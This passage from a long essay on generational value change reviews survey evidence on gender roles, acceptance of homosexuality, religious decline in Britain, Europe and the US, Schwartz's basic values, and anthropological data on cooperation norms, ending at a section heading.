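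Many people who support women's right to work would still give men priority when jobs are scarce. In a 22-nation survey by the Pew Research Center (2010), 61% of Egyptians said women should be able to work outside the home, and 75% said men had more right to scarce jobs, so at least 36% held both views. In IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), about 6% of respondents in Northern Ireland favored men for scarce jobs in 2022. The two surveys offered different answer options, but the gap between Egypt and Northern Ireland is about 2.2 standard deviations on the latent scale, five times the change in Western Europe over 16 years.

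### Gender stereotypes in a century of text

Historians who want to go back before the first polls can look for stereotypes in print. One method uses word embeddings, in which a computer program gives each word a list of numbers according to the words that appear near it. Words that keep similar company get similar numbers. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used a separate set of embeddings for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. In simplified form, their measure is

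gender score = distance from words for men − distance from words for women

A word with a positive score is closer to words such as "she" and "her". The researchers checked occupations' scores against the census. Jobs with equal numbers of women and men scored about zero, and in every decade a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12% female. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved steadily towards zero as women entered more occupations.

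Adjectives are more interesting, because censuses don't record traits such as being logical. Words for intelligence were strongly associated with men in the early decades and then moved towards women, especially after the 1960s. Words for physical appearance showed no clear trend. In 1910 the adjectives closest to women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate", and in 1990 they included "maternal", "caring" and "emotional". When Garg and colleagues compared the scores of all the adjectives between decades, they found a sharp break between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the American women's movement.

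A change in the mix of books can also cause a break like that. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, point out that Google Books, a common source for such studies, includes roughly one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a monograph that sold 200 copies. Scientific writing also takes up a growing share of the collection. The capitalised word "Figure", as in a caption, overtook "figure" in the 1960s, just before the break in the adjectives. Garg and colleagues used a collection balanced by genre, which should reduce the problem, and they found no sharp break when they repeated the analysis with Hispanic surnames. If a change in the mix of books were the only cause, it should have disturbed those results too.

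The embeddings measure which words appear near each other, so even a perfect sample of print wouldn't show whether writers approved of the ideas they mentioned. An essayist who attacks the idea that women are emotional puts "women" and "emotional" in the same sentence, just as someone who believes it does. Scores for occupations may also change simply because more women become doctors. The embeddings are good evidence that American writers came to describe women differently, and they support the polls on when this happened, but they can't show how many readers agreed.

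### The rise in acceptance of homosexuality

The GSS has asked about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex since 1973. The change in views came late, according to figures from Demo Memo (2022).

| | Always wrong | Not wrong at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1973 | 73% | 11% |
| 1990 | 76% | 13% |
| 2000 | 59% | 29% |
| 2010 | 46% | 43% |
| 2021 | 27% | 61% |

The survey's switch to new interview methods in 2021 explains little of the shift toward acceptance, because 58% of respondents had already answered "not wrong at all" in 2018, as *Political alignment and beliefs about homosexuality* (Downey) reports. The share was 63% by 2022, according to Baptist News Global.

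We can also check the latent scale by estimating the shift separately from each of the question's two extreme answers. From 1990 to 2021, the rise in "not wrong at all" implies a shift of 1.4 SD, and the fall in "always wrong" implies 1.3 SD. The two estimates would differ much more if attitudes had changed only among people who were already fairly tolerant.

Support for legal same-sex marriage rose at nearly the same speed. According to Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.*, it was 27% when Gallup first asked in 1996, 42% in 2004, and 71% in 2022 and 2023, and it has slipped slightly since. Views changed noticeably faster here than on the questions about women.

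| American opinion | First | Last | Shift | Shift per 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would vote for a woman as president | 33% (1937) | 93% (2020) | 1.9 SD | 0.6 SD |
| Approve of a married woman earning | 18% (1936) | 55% (1969) | 1.0 SD | 0.8 SD |
| Same-sex relations not wrong at all | 11% (1973) | 61% (2021) | 1.5 SD | 0.8 SD |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal | 27% (1996) | 71% (2022) | 1.2 SD | 1.1 SD |

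Among the American trends measured over several decades, only approval of marriage between Black and white people, at 1.3 SD per generation, has risen faster than acceptance of homosexuality. Politeness to interviewers probably doesn't explain most of this change, since implicit bias against gay people also fell steeply.

### How many people changed their minds?

Support for same-sex marriage rose by 44 points between 1996 and 2022, slightly more than generational replacement alone could have produced. With one-sixtieth of adults replaced each year, replacement would have added only 43 points even if everyone entering the adult population supported same-sex marriage and everyone leaving it opposed it. A more realistic 50-point gap in support between the two groups, still wider than the gap between young and old Western Europeans in 1981, would account for 22 points. Adults who changed their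 minds probably account for at least half of the rise.

The earlier GSS figures are consistent with this. Between 1973 and 1990, more than a quarter of the adult population turned over, yet the share who saw nothing wrong in same-sex relations rose by only two points. Either young adults then were not much more tolerant than their grandparents, or older people became less tolerant, perhaps during the AIDS epidemic, and offset the effect of this turnover.

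Studies that follow people or cohorts over time also find that adults changed their views. In the American panels, most opinions were settled, and gay rights was the main exception. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey cite work by Raül Tormos that found considerable change within cohorts across the rich democracies. *Sexual Prejudice Declined across Generational Cohorts and Genders*, a New Zealand panel study covering 2014 to 2024, reports that prejudice fell in both older and younger generations.

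### Contact, argument, media and law

Many adults changed their minds about homosexuality, while few did so on most other subjects. One possible reason is that they discovered they already knew someone gay. A white family in a segregated suburb could go for decades without a Black relative or neighbour, but gay people are born into every kind of family, and when one comes out, the parents have to reconcile their opinion with their love for their child.

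Some evidence supports this. Daniel DellaPosta (2018) used the GSS panel that began in 2006 and found that people who already had a gay acquaintance moved further towards supporting same-sex marriage over the next four years than people who did not. Because the acquaintance came first, this is better evidence than a simple correlation, although people with gay acquaintances may also have had friends and news sources whose views were changing. Direct contact probably can't explain the whole change. If knowing a gay person raised support by 20 points, and the share of people who know one rose by 50 points, support would rise by 10 points, less than a quarter of the actual change.

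In 2014 the journal *Science* published a study in which a single doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser appeared to produce lasting support for same-sex marriage. It retracted the paper the next year, after other researchers found signs that the data were not real. Two of those researchers, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then ran an experiment in Miami on prejudice against transgender people. A conversation of about ten minutes, in which voters talked about times when others had judged them, reduced prejudice for at least three months. It worked whether or not the canvasser was transgender, which suggests that a sympathetic conversation can have some of the same effect as contact with a member of the group. The experiment shows that such conversations can change minds, but few Americans ever had one with a canvasser, so it doesn't show how most people's views changed.

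The GSS answers began to shift around 1990, and the sitcom *Will & Grace*, which had a gay man as a lead character, first aired in 1998. Television is a popular explanation for the trend, and programmes like this one may have sped it up, but they came too late to have started it. The influence of party leaders is also a weak explanation. Most Democrats have supported same-sex marriage since 2004, eight years before President Obama endorsed it, and Republican support rose over the same decades although most Republican leaders were opposed.

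The law mostly followed opinion as well. Support rose above 50% in late 2012 and was still above it in June 2015, when the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) found that after the ruling people thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own views had not changed. Over a longer period the law may matter more. The New Zealand researchers cite an American study in which legalisation raised support more among younger people than among older ones. Children who grow up with married gay neighbours may never learn to see them as unusual.

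None of these explanations is sufficient alone, and they probably reinforced one another. As more people came out, more of their relatives became sympathetic, which made it safer for others to come out. This loop could explain why opinion changed so little for so long and then changed so fast, but nobody has measured how much of the rise it produced.

### Adultery

Americans have become more accepting of premarital sex and of gay and lesbian relations, but not of extramarital affairs. Downey's *Sexual morality* found that the share who think sex before marriage is always or almost always wrong fell from about 47% in 1972 to about 20% in 2024. In the GSS, about 70% of respondents said in 1973 that extramarital sex was always wrong, and around three-quarters said so in the late 2010s. Gallup found that the share who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001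 to 71% in 2022, while fewer than one in ten accepted an affair in either year.

An affair usually involves deceiving a spouse, while a gay couple need not deceive anyone. People may therefore have kept much the same standard about honesty and harm while dropping a separate rule about which adults may sleep together.

### Sexual norms across countries

*Emancipating Sexuality* (Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel, 2015) makes the widest comparison. It combines World Values Survey answers on whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable into an index from 0 to 1, with an SD of 0.28 across individuals. In 50 societies with surveys at least ten years apart, the average rose by 0.10 (0.36 SD) in about 17 years. In eleven rich countries, it rose by 0.20 (0.7 SD) in the 27 years between the first and fifth waves of the survey. Support for gender equality rose by only 0.10 in the same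 countries.

The 50 societies varied widely around the average. The index rose by more than 0.05 in 37 of them, fell by more than 0.05 in five, and changed little in the other eight. The latest scores ranged from 0.80 in Sweden to 0.03 in Bangladesh. Because scores cannot be below 0, Bangladesh can have gained at most 0.03, Zimbabwe 0.05, Jordan 0.06 and Nigeria 0.09. At the average pace of the 50 societies, a country starting at Bangladesh's score would need about 130 years to reach Sweden's.

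Alexander and colleagues argue that longer lives, smaller families, more schooling and higher incomes make personal freedom more useful, and that people then come to value it. In matters of sex, they think this happens only where religion loses influence. Countries that became more secular also became more accepting. When a country's secular score rose by 0.1 more than another's, its acceptance index rose by about 0.06 more. They think religious revivals after communism held back acceptance in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine.

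China fits this pattern less well, because it is not very religious but has strict sexual norms. The researchers attribute this to a Confucian tradition that upheld the family without relying on religion. The link between secular and sexual values is also weaker evidence of causation than it seems, because both were measured in the same interviews, and something else, such as moving to a city, could make people both less religious and more permissive about sex.

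In the eleven rich countries, every cohort became more accepting as it aged, and the gaps between cohorts stayed about the same. Opinion there therefore moved both because people changed their minds and because younger cohorts replaced older ones, as in the United States. Replacement changes opinion much less in the Muslim-majority countries, sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, where young people are only slightly more accepting than their elders. Sexual norms there will move slowly for decades unless adults change their minds or later cohorts differ more.

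## How much religious belief and practice is lost between generations?

Countries that became more accepting of homosexuality, abortion and divorce also tended to become more secular, so the speed of religious decline matters for other values too. That speed depends on whether one counts belonging to a religion, attending services, believing in God or considering religion important in life, since many people do only some of these. *How countries lose religion* (Deseret News, 2025) describes a survey in which 92% of Brazilians with no religious affiliation believed in God, compared with 10% of unaffiliated Swedes.

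### Belonging, attendance and belief in Britain

A government count in 1851 found about half of Britain's population in church on one Sunday. Recent counts by clergy put the share at around 6%, according to a chapter by the sociologists David Voas and Steve Bruce for the research organisation NatCen. The table shows their figures from the British Social Attitudes survey, with each change converted to the latent scale.

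| | First survey | 2018 | Shift per decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifies as Christian | 66% (1983) | 38% | −0.2 SD |
| Prays at least occasionally | 67% (1998) | 49% | −0.2 SD |
| Believes in life after death | 50% (1998) | 42% | −0.1 SD |
| Attends a service weekly | 12% (1998) | 11% | almost none |
| Is certain that God exists | 21% (1998) | 19% | almost none |

The last two rows look stable mainly because the population changed. NatCen's *Is there a religious revival in Britain?* reports that 97% of weekly worshippers were Christians in 1983, but two-thirds were in 2018. Weekly churchgoing therefore fell from about 13% of adults to 8%, while more people went to mosques and temples. Muslims were about 6% of the 2018 sample but a third of those who were certain that God exists.

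In *Religion in Britain* (2005), Voas and Alasdair Crockett found that religious belief had declined at the same rate as affiliation and attendance. This contradicts some sociologists' argument that the British go on believing after they stop belonging. Belief in life after death is a partial exception. In 2018, 13% of people aged 18 to 24 definitely ruled it out, compared with 26% of those aged 55 or over. Voas and Bruce suggest that the young, with most of their lives ahead of them, vaguely assume they will carry on forever.

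### What parents pass on

Voas explains the decline mainly by upbringing. In this account, people are on average less religious than their parents, stay about as religious through adulthood, and raise children who are less religious still. In Britain, two religious parents have about a 50% chance of passing on their religion, and one religious parent has about half that chance. Parents with no religion almost always raise children who also have none.

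Each religious parent therefore adds about 25 percentage points to a child's chance of being religious. If a share r of parents are religious, the average child has 2r religious parents, so the share of religious children is

0.25 × 2r = r ÷ 2

A population that is 80% religious would have children who are 40% religious and grandchildren who are 20% religious. Voas and Bruce call this a half-life of one generation. The result is the same whether or not religious people marry each other.

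Some religious groups keep far more of the people raised in them than others do. In 2018, the share of people who still identified with the group they were raised in was 93% for Muslims, 55% for Catholics, 47% for Anglicans and 27% for Methodists. About 6% of people raised without a religion had acquired one. If that rate continued and half the children of religious families stayed religious, the religious share of the population would stop falling at around 11%, where converts would balance losses.

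The same cohort pattern appears across Europe. *The Rise and Fall of Fuzzy Fidelity in Europe* (Voas, 2009) combined 2002–2003 survey answers on affiliation, attendance, prayer, self-rated religiosity and the importance of religion. Later cohorts were less religious than earlier ones in 21 of the 22 countries. Young Italians were closer in religiosity to older Swedes than to their own grandparents.

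People might instead become more devout as they age. Voas replies that this would probably produce jumps around marriage, parenthood or old age, whereas the curves are smooth. Israel, the remaining country, showed no such age gap, which is some evidence against an ageing effect, but devout Israeli Jews have more children, and this could hide the effect. Repeated surveys provide better evidence. Attendance fell in every European country studied over the last three decades of the twentieth century, whereas if people grew more religious with age, each new generation of old people would have attended about as often as the last.

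Adults sometimes change their religious label. The share of Britons who identify as Anglican fell by 28 percentage points between 1983 and 2018. In 2018, 33% of people aged 75 or over were Anglican, compared with 1% of those aged 18 to 24. If the gap had been that size throughout the period, generational replacement would have lowered the Anglican share by only about 19 points. The gap may have been wider in the past, but the share of Britons calling themselves Christian with no denomination also rose by 10 points, and some of them had probably called themselves Anglican before.

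Many Europeans are neither religious nor wholly secular. They might marry in church and believe in "something", but religion plays little part in their lives. Voas calls this "fuzzy fidelity" and argues that it is a stage on the way out of religion. In his model, which covers 200 years, the fuzzy group grows as the religious group shrinks, then declines once secular people outnumber religious ones. Later British data fit this pattern. Between 1998 and 2018, the share who went to services occasionally but less than monthly fell from 19% to 13%, while the share who called themselves very or extremely non-religious rose from 14% to 33%.

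### Which part of religion goes first?

*The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries lose religion in a fixed order. People first stop attending services, then stop considering religion important, and finally stop identifying with it. The idea is that each generation gives up the most demanding part first, and attending services takes more time and effort than identifying with a religion. Children who rarely see their parents act on their faith are also less likely to take it seriously.

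To test this, the researchers compared adults under 40 with older adults in Pew surveys from 111 countries. In highly religious Senegal, the two groups differed only in attendance at services. In moderately religious countries they differed on all three measures, and in very secular Denmark they differed mostly in whether they belonged to a religion. World Values Survey data from 58 countries showed the same order.

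However, a single general decline could produce this order without separate stages. In the average country in the Pew data, 40% of people attended weekly, 54% considered religion very important and 88% identified with a religion. An age gap is easiest to see on a measure near 50%. For example, if young people were 0.3 standard deviations less religious than their elders on one underlying scale, weekly attendance of 50% among the elders would correspond to 38% among the young. Affiliation of 98% would correspond to 96%, a difference a survey could easily miss. Stolz and colleagues found that one dimension captured 88% of the variation in their three measures, which fits this simpler explanation. Their sequence would still help predict which survey answers change next.

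There is less evidence on change over time. Only 17 countries had at least five rounds of surveys, covering at most 40 years. The researchers estimated from these that the whole decline takes close to 250 years, but they had to assume that every country moves at the same average pace. South Africa, one of the 17, became more religious on all three measures.

### After communism and in Muslim-majority countries

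Russia, Serbia, Georgia, Tajikistan and other eastern post-communist countries do not follow the sequence. Age gaps in religiosity there are small, and sometimes the young are more religious than the old. Stolz and colleagues suggest that communist governments suppressed religion and that nationalism helped revive it after 1990. Poland, Lithuania, Slovakia and the Czech Republic also had communist governments but no comparable revival, and they fit the model fairly well.

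The researchers admit that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. They also expect the revival to fade, though nobody can check that yet. But the exception is compatible with upbringing being important. Older Russians grew up under official atheism and younger ones during the revival, so if childhood matters most, the usual age gap should be missing.

In Muslim-majority countries, younger adults attend worship less often and are less likely to consider religion very important, but they still identify as Muslim. These countries may be at an early stage of the same decline, or most people there may keep identifying as Muslim indefinitely. Leaving Islam openly is dangerous in some of these countries, so some people who have privately left may still tell surveys they are Muslim.

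### The American plateau

Religion has declined in the United States, which once looked like an exception to secularisation. In 1948, 2% of Americans told Gallup they had no religion. By 2025, 24% did, according to Gallup's *Americans' Religious Engagement Holds at Lower Levels*. The share who considered religion very important fell from 70–75% in the 1950s and 1960s to 47% that year. On the latent scale, affiliation fell by about 0.4 SD per 25-year generation and importance by about 0.3 SD.

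The decline then seemed to stop. *Religion Holds Steady in America* (Smith, 2025) reports that since 2020 about 70% of adults in Pew's surveys have identified with a religion, with no clear trend in prayer, attendance or how important people say religion is to them. Before that, Americans in every cohort had become less religious as they aged, which is more change among adults than Voas's account allows for. Since 2020, each cohort has stayed about as religious as it was.

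The replacement of older generations by less religious younger ones may still be lowering the share of Americans who identify with a religion. In 2025, 83% of the oldest Americans did so, compared with 55% of those born between 1995 and 2002. With a 28-point gap, replacement lowers the overall share by only a little over two points in five years, which year-to-year variation in survey results could easily hide. So the plateau is good evidence that adults have stopped leaving religion in large numbers, but it doesn't show that the long decline is over.

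Young adults are less religious than people of the same age were in the past. In Pew's surveys, 74% of those aged 18 to 24 identified with a religion in 2007, 63% in 2014 and 56% in 2023–24. Reports of a revival nevertheless focus on the young. In the 2023–24 survey, 30% of adults born between 2003 and 2006 attended services at least monthly, compared with 24% of those born between 1995 and 2002. But Pew found a similar gap in 2007, when the youngest adults attended slightly more than people a few years older, and by 2014 they attended less. Smith attributes the pattern to the many youngest adults who still live with their parents and follow the family's habits for a while.

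Gallup's results for young men are the best evidence for a return to religion. The share of them who called religion very important rose from 28% to 42%, according to Axios' *Religious resurgence stirs Gen Z* (2026), and Gallup found that their attendance rose too. Pew instead attributes the closing gap between young men and young women to women becoming less religious. If the share had risen 14 points among young men and stayed the same among young women, it should have risen about seven points in their cohort as a whole. But Cooperman (2026), in *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, found no clear evidence that any cohort Pew can track had become more religious in recent years. A few more years of data should show whether Gallup's results reflect a reversal or noise.

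### Britain's "quiet revival"

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, announced a revival in Britain. Two large YouGov polls suggested that the share of adults who go to church at least monthly had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024, and from 4% to 16% among those aged 18 to 24.

Critics questioned the sampling, because YouGov surveys volunteers from its online panel, while the British Social Attitudes survey selects addresses at random. In the random samples, monthly churchgoing fell from 12% to 9% over the same years, and only 7% of people under 35 went that often in 2024. In March 2026 the Bible Society withdrew its report after YouGov admitted that the 2024 sample was faulty. Premier Christian News reported that YouGov had not switched on controls that screen out people who live abroad, answer repeatedly or rush through the questions.

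Bogus answers distort a survey most when it measures something rare. If 7% of young people go to church monthly, but a fifth of the respondents are bogus and half of those say they go monthly, the poll result will be about 16%.

Some congregations may look younger even if no more young people attend, because churchgoing has fallen more among older people. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) found that weekly churchgoing among people aged 70 or over halved from 18% in 2017 to 9% in 2025, while among those under 35 it went from 5% to 4%.

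### Birth rates and the world total

Religion can decline in every country while the world becomes more religious. If two countries of equal size are 90% and 40% religious, the overall share is 65%. If both then fall by five points, but the more religious country doubles in population while the other stays the same size, the overall share rises to 68%.

Something like this may be happening, because poorer countries are on average more religious and have higher birth rates. Stolz and colleagues think this could raise the religious share of the world's population in the short to medium term, but expect it to fall in the long run if those countries go through the same decline.

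High birth rates do much less to maintain the religious share of a population where many children leave religion. At British rates of transmission, and without converts, religious people would need more than twice as many children as everyone else to keep their share.

### Does losing religion change other moral views?

Religious people are usually stricter about sex, so having fewer of them should make a country more permissive, but the direct effect is modest. The unaffiliated share of Americans has risen by 22 points since 1948. Even if unaffiliated people were 40 points more likely than others to see nothing wrong in same-sex relations, that rise would add only about 9 points to overall acceptance. Acceptance rose by 50 points between 1973 and 2021. On the latent scale, it rose about twice as fast as affiliation fell.

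Most of the change must therefore have happened among people who kept a religion. The same seems true in Britain, where 58% of Anglicans in NatCen's data saw nothing wrong at all in same-sex relations, and 74% saw nothing wrong in sex before marriage. Religion could still have had a larger indirect effect if churches lost authority over their remaining members. In 2018, 71% of Britons with a religion agreed that religious leaders should not try to influence how people vote, not far below the 81% among those without one.

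Secularisation may also affect views that have little to do with sex. Ruck found that after secular values rose in a country, confidence in its institutions tended to fall. This order is consistent with people losing deference to the church first and to other institutions afterwards, but something else, such as rising education, could have caused both changes. Some religious rules keep their support even as religion declines. For example, Americans condemn adultery about as widely as they did in 1973, although far fewer of them now belong to a church that forbids it.

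## Which values have stayed the same?

Like the condemnation of adultery, most of the World Values Survey answers that Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey compared barely changed. But pollsters mostly ask about disputed issues, so their questions are a poor guide to the full range of values that have stayed the same. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed his questionnaires to cover every basic kind of value, including those that nobody disputes.

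### Ten basic values

Schwartz reasoned that people everywhere have bodily needs, have to coordinate with others, and belong to groups that have to survive. He derived ten values from these requirements.

| Value | What it aims at | Average rank in 13 countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | 1 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 2= |
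| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | 2= |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4 |
| Conformity | Restraint that keeps people from upsetting others or breaking rules | 5 |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | 6 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | 8 |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's religion or family | 9 |
| Power | Control over people and resources | 10 |

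Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Someone who cares a lot about stimulation, for example, usually cares less about security.

In the original questionnaire, people rate more than fifty single values, such as honesty and wealth, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The European Social Survey uses a shorter version that describes 21 imaginary people, one of whom looks for adventures and likes to take risks. Respondents say how similar each one is to them. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually calculate

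score for a value = average rating of its items − the person's average rating of all items

The scores therefore measure priorities. If everyone came to care more about all ten values by the same amount, the scores would not change.

The ranks in the table come from *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001), which used roughly representative samples of adults from 13 countries or from places within them. Schwartz and Bardi also surveyed about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and 19,000 students in 54. The mean correlation between each country's ratings and the average of the other countries' ratings was 0.92 for the adults, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students. On average, all three groups rated benevolence highest and power lowest. They argue that a group cannot last unless its members support one another, so parents teach helpfulness and loyalty early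 and discourage the pursuit of power because it often harms others.

Agreement on how to rank values was weaker in Africa. Black African teachers and students put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that this comes from growing up in households of more than ten people, where children have little privacy and daily life depends on everyone following the rules. If they are right, the ranking depends partly on how people live and may have been different elsewhere when families were larger.

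Two rankings can also correlate highly despite large differences. American students ranked hedonism third and universalism seventh, while students elsewhere, on average, ranked universalism third and hedonism seventh. The American ranking still correlates at about 0.75 with the average ranking because benevolence and the bottom three values are in their usual places.

Power might rank last because people don't like to admit wanting it. Schwartz and Bardi reply that people who want to make a good impression don't rate the popular values any higher than others do. But comparing people in this way would miss a reluctance that everyone shares.

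### Two decades of European answers

Even a ranking of values that many countries share may change over time. *Trends in value priorities across Western Europe* (Mentus, 2024) tracked values in 12 countries from 2002 to 2020. Tradition and stimulation showed no significant trend. Benevolence, universalism, self-direction and hedonism rose slightly, while security, conformity, achievement and power fell slightly.

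Behaviour and attitudes changed more than values did over the same years. Lindström, Guetto and Vignoli (2026), in *Value Change and the New Wave of Fertility Postponement in Western Europe*, examined women in their twenties and thirties. Between 2002–2005 and 2018–2022, the share of women in their thirties who had no children rose from about 24% to 34%, and religiosity declined. Yet their average score on the conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) fell by less than 0.1, or under 0.2 SD. Acceptance of gay people rose across 15 European Union countries between 2002 and 2016, according to the European Social Survey's *The Human Values Scale* (2023), although it fell in Hungary.

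Basic values can shift too, as they did in southern Europe. Women there moved 0.3 to 0.4 SD towards openness to change, which combines self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, and moved away from conservation by about as much. At that pace they would move about 0.5 SD in a 25-year generation, nearly as fast as Americans came to accept a woman as president. Casanova's *Human Values* also reports a change at the top of the value hierarchy in 13 EU countries between 2002 and 2018. But the leading values have similar scores, so a small shift can reorder them.

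All these trends depend on the survey questions measuring the same thing over time. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* tested this with surveys from 2002 to 2024. The answers stayed linked to the underlying values in the same way throughout in only 17 of 35 countries. In the other 18, changes in how people read the questions could partly explain an apparent trend or an apparent lack of one.

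Individuals can change even when averages stay stable. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. In 2008 the millennials scored 0.98 points higher on stimulation than the oldest generation. Judging by the yearly trends in the study, about two-thirds of that gap had closed by 2020, mainly because the millennials had changed. They also came to care more about security and the welfare of others. Their greater taste for pleasure did not fade, so that difference may be generational.

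German panel data show a similar pattern. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues found that people's values kept changing until about age 40. If every generation starts out adventurous and settles down in the same way, individuals' values can change a good deal while those of the population as a whole stay the same.

Cohorts differ mostly in how they weigh openness to change against conservation, one of the two axes of Schwartz's circle. Dobewall and colleagues found that later-born cohorts across most of Europe were more open to change and less attached to conservation. Relative to personal success, later cohorts cared less about others in much of Eastern Europe but more in Germany, Finland and Sweden. In Lithuania, Mockaitis and colleagues found cohort effects on openness and conservation but none on caring for others or on personal success. Dobewall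 and colleagues did not separate out period effects, so some of what they attribute to ageing may come from events between 2002 and 2015.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

Survey evidence on basic values goes back only a few decades. Anthropologists' descriptions of small societies go back further and cover people whom no pollster ever reached. Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used them to test the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

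- helping kin;
- helping one's group;
- returning favours;
- being brave;
- deferring to superiors;
- dividing disputed resources fairly;
- respecting what others already possess.

The researchers took texts on 60 societies from an archive and selected the paragraphs it had labelled as being about ethics. Coders then looked for passages that called any of the seven behaviours good or bad, including by describing it as a duty or a virtue. They found 962 such judgments, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of the owner. They were still valuing one of the seven behaviours, bravery, over another, respect for property.

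The near-perfect score is less impressive given how the passages were written and selected. An anthropologist is likely to write "they value generosity" after hearing elders describe how people ought to behave, and may never hear from those who disagree. The coders also searched for seven behaviours chosen in advance, several of which were described in words that already imply approval. For example, a writer who disapproved of someone taking a risk would probably have called it "recklessness" rather than "bravery".

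Gaps in the texts are another weakness. The researchers found most of the seven behaviours in most of the societies, but not all of them in every society. A missing passage might mean that people there did not care about the behaviour, or only that the visitor never asked. If a quarter of all societies did not approve of a behaviour, there would still be about a 6% chance that judgments recorded in ten randomly chosen societies would all be approving. With thirty societies, the chance would be practically zero.

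*Moral Universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to another 196 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each behaviour. It again found most of the seven behaviours in most societies. A word count can show that a text discusses property or kinship, but it can't distinguish praise from blame.

The study also did not measure whom people owed this good treatment. The 60 societies include the Iban of Borneo, who honoured young men for taking enemies' heads, and the Tlingit of Alaska, who held slaves. Both could score perfectly on bravery and on helping the group. Approving of all seven also does not settle what someone should do when two of them conflict, as when a chief orders a man to hand over his brother.

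Subject to those limits, the result is good evidence that approval of some forms of cooperation is very old, or that people keep arriving at it independently. Societies separated for thousands of years would be unlikely to agree so closely if each generation were free to drop loyalty to kin or the duty to return a favour.

### Did the values hold while the circle widened?

This agreement could coexist with the large changes in attitudes if core values stay the same while people change their beliefs about facts and about whom those values apply to. The historian William Lecky wrote in 1869 that benevolence first extends only to the family, then to a class, a nation and all humanity, and finally to animals.

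Much of the argument over slavery fits this account. The Germantown settlers appealed to the golden rule, which slave-owning Christians also taught their children. Aristotle's defence of slavery rested on an empirical claim, that some people cannot plan for themselves. Calhoun insisted that slavery was good for both races, which he would have had no reason to say if he thought the welfare of the enslaved counted for nothing.

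But some people approved of slavery, or took part in it, without any such mistake. The Roman jurist Florentinus defined slavery as an institution that subjects one person to another's ownership "contrary to nature", and Roman lawyers went on applying the law of slavery for centuries. Equiano, who had once been enslaved himself, helped choose slaves for a plantation in 1776. He already knew that Africans were human and that they suffered. Before he joined the campaign against the slave trade, he probably came to give their freedom more weight relative to other things.

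A wider circle of moral concern can't explain changed views on punishing children, because the mothers of Muncie surely cared about their children in 1924. A changed belief about facts might explain them, if parents once thought that hitting made children good and later came to doubt it. In an experiment with 520 parents, George Holden and colleagues (2014) found that those who read short summaries of research on the harm associated with spanking became less favourable to it, while a control group did not change.

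This doesn't show that all of the historical change happened this way. Muncie mothers also went from putting strict obedience well ahead of independence to the reverse, which looks like a change in what they wanted for their children. A defender of constant values could answer that the mothers always wanted their children to do well in life, and came to believe that independence would serve them better in modern jobs. That may be true, but almost any change could be explained this way, so the theory needs a test it could fail.

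The theory would fail if people agreed on the facts and on who counts, and still reached different judgments. For example, a pollster could ask whether spanking would be acceptable if it reliably made children behave better and did no lasting harm. If the share who say no rose over the decades, parents would be giving more weight to a child's pain or dignity. No long-running poll has included this question. Experiments could also count against the theory if correcting people's factual beliefs left their judgments unchanged.

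Schwartz's theory also complicates the claim that "core" values have stayed the same. He treats concern for close others (benevolence) and concern for everyone (universalism) as separate values. In his terms, someone who starts to care about strangers has changed their values, because universalism has moved up in their ranking. Saying that their values stayed the same and only their circle of concern widened is another way to describe the same change.

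### How general is the value?

Whether a value has changed often depends on how broadly one states it. "Care for your kin" seems constant, while opinion on who may marry whom has changed a lot. Hardly anyone disputes that parents should care for their children, but fewer people than before think that good care includes spanking them hard.

Broad statements of value tend to survive because people can keep the words and change what they apply them to. Ancient Greek and Roman parents could lawfully leave an unwanted newborn outdoors to die, yet most of them would still have agreed that parents should care for their children. Planters cited respect for property to defend keeping slaves, and an abolitionist could accept that principle but argue that a man first of all owns himself.

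A value as vague as "do what is right" can never lose support, because it rules nothing out. Nearly everything changes when values are described in great detail. For example, no one in 1950 had a view on using a phone at dinner. The rule against adultery is informative because it is specific and has stayed stable, even though it forbids something many people want to do.

Whether to compare specific attitudes or general values depends on the question. A forecast of a referendum on marriage requires knowing voters' attitudes to marriage, and knowing that they love their families will not help. To judge whether we could explain our reasons to our great-great-grandparents, we need to compare general values, where we are more likely to find common ground. The AI researcher Katja Grace and the economist Robin Hanson have debated how far core values change between generations, but nobody can check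 an answer unless it specifies how general those values are.

### What people think has changed

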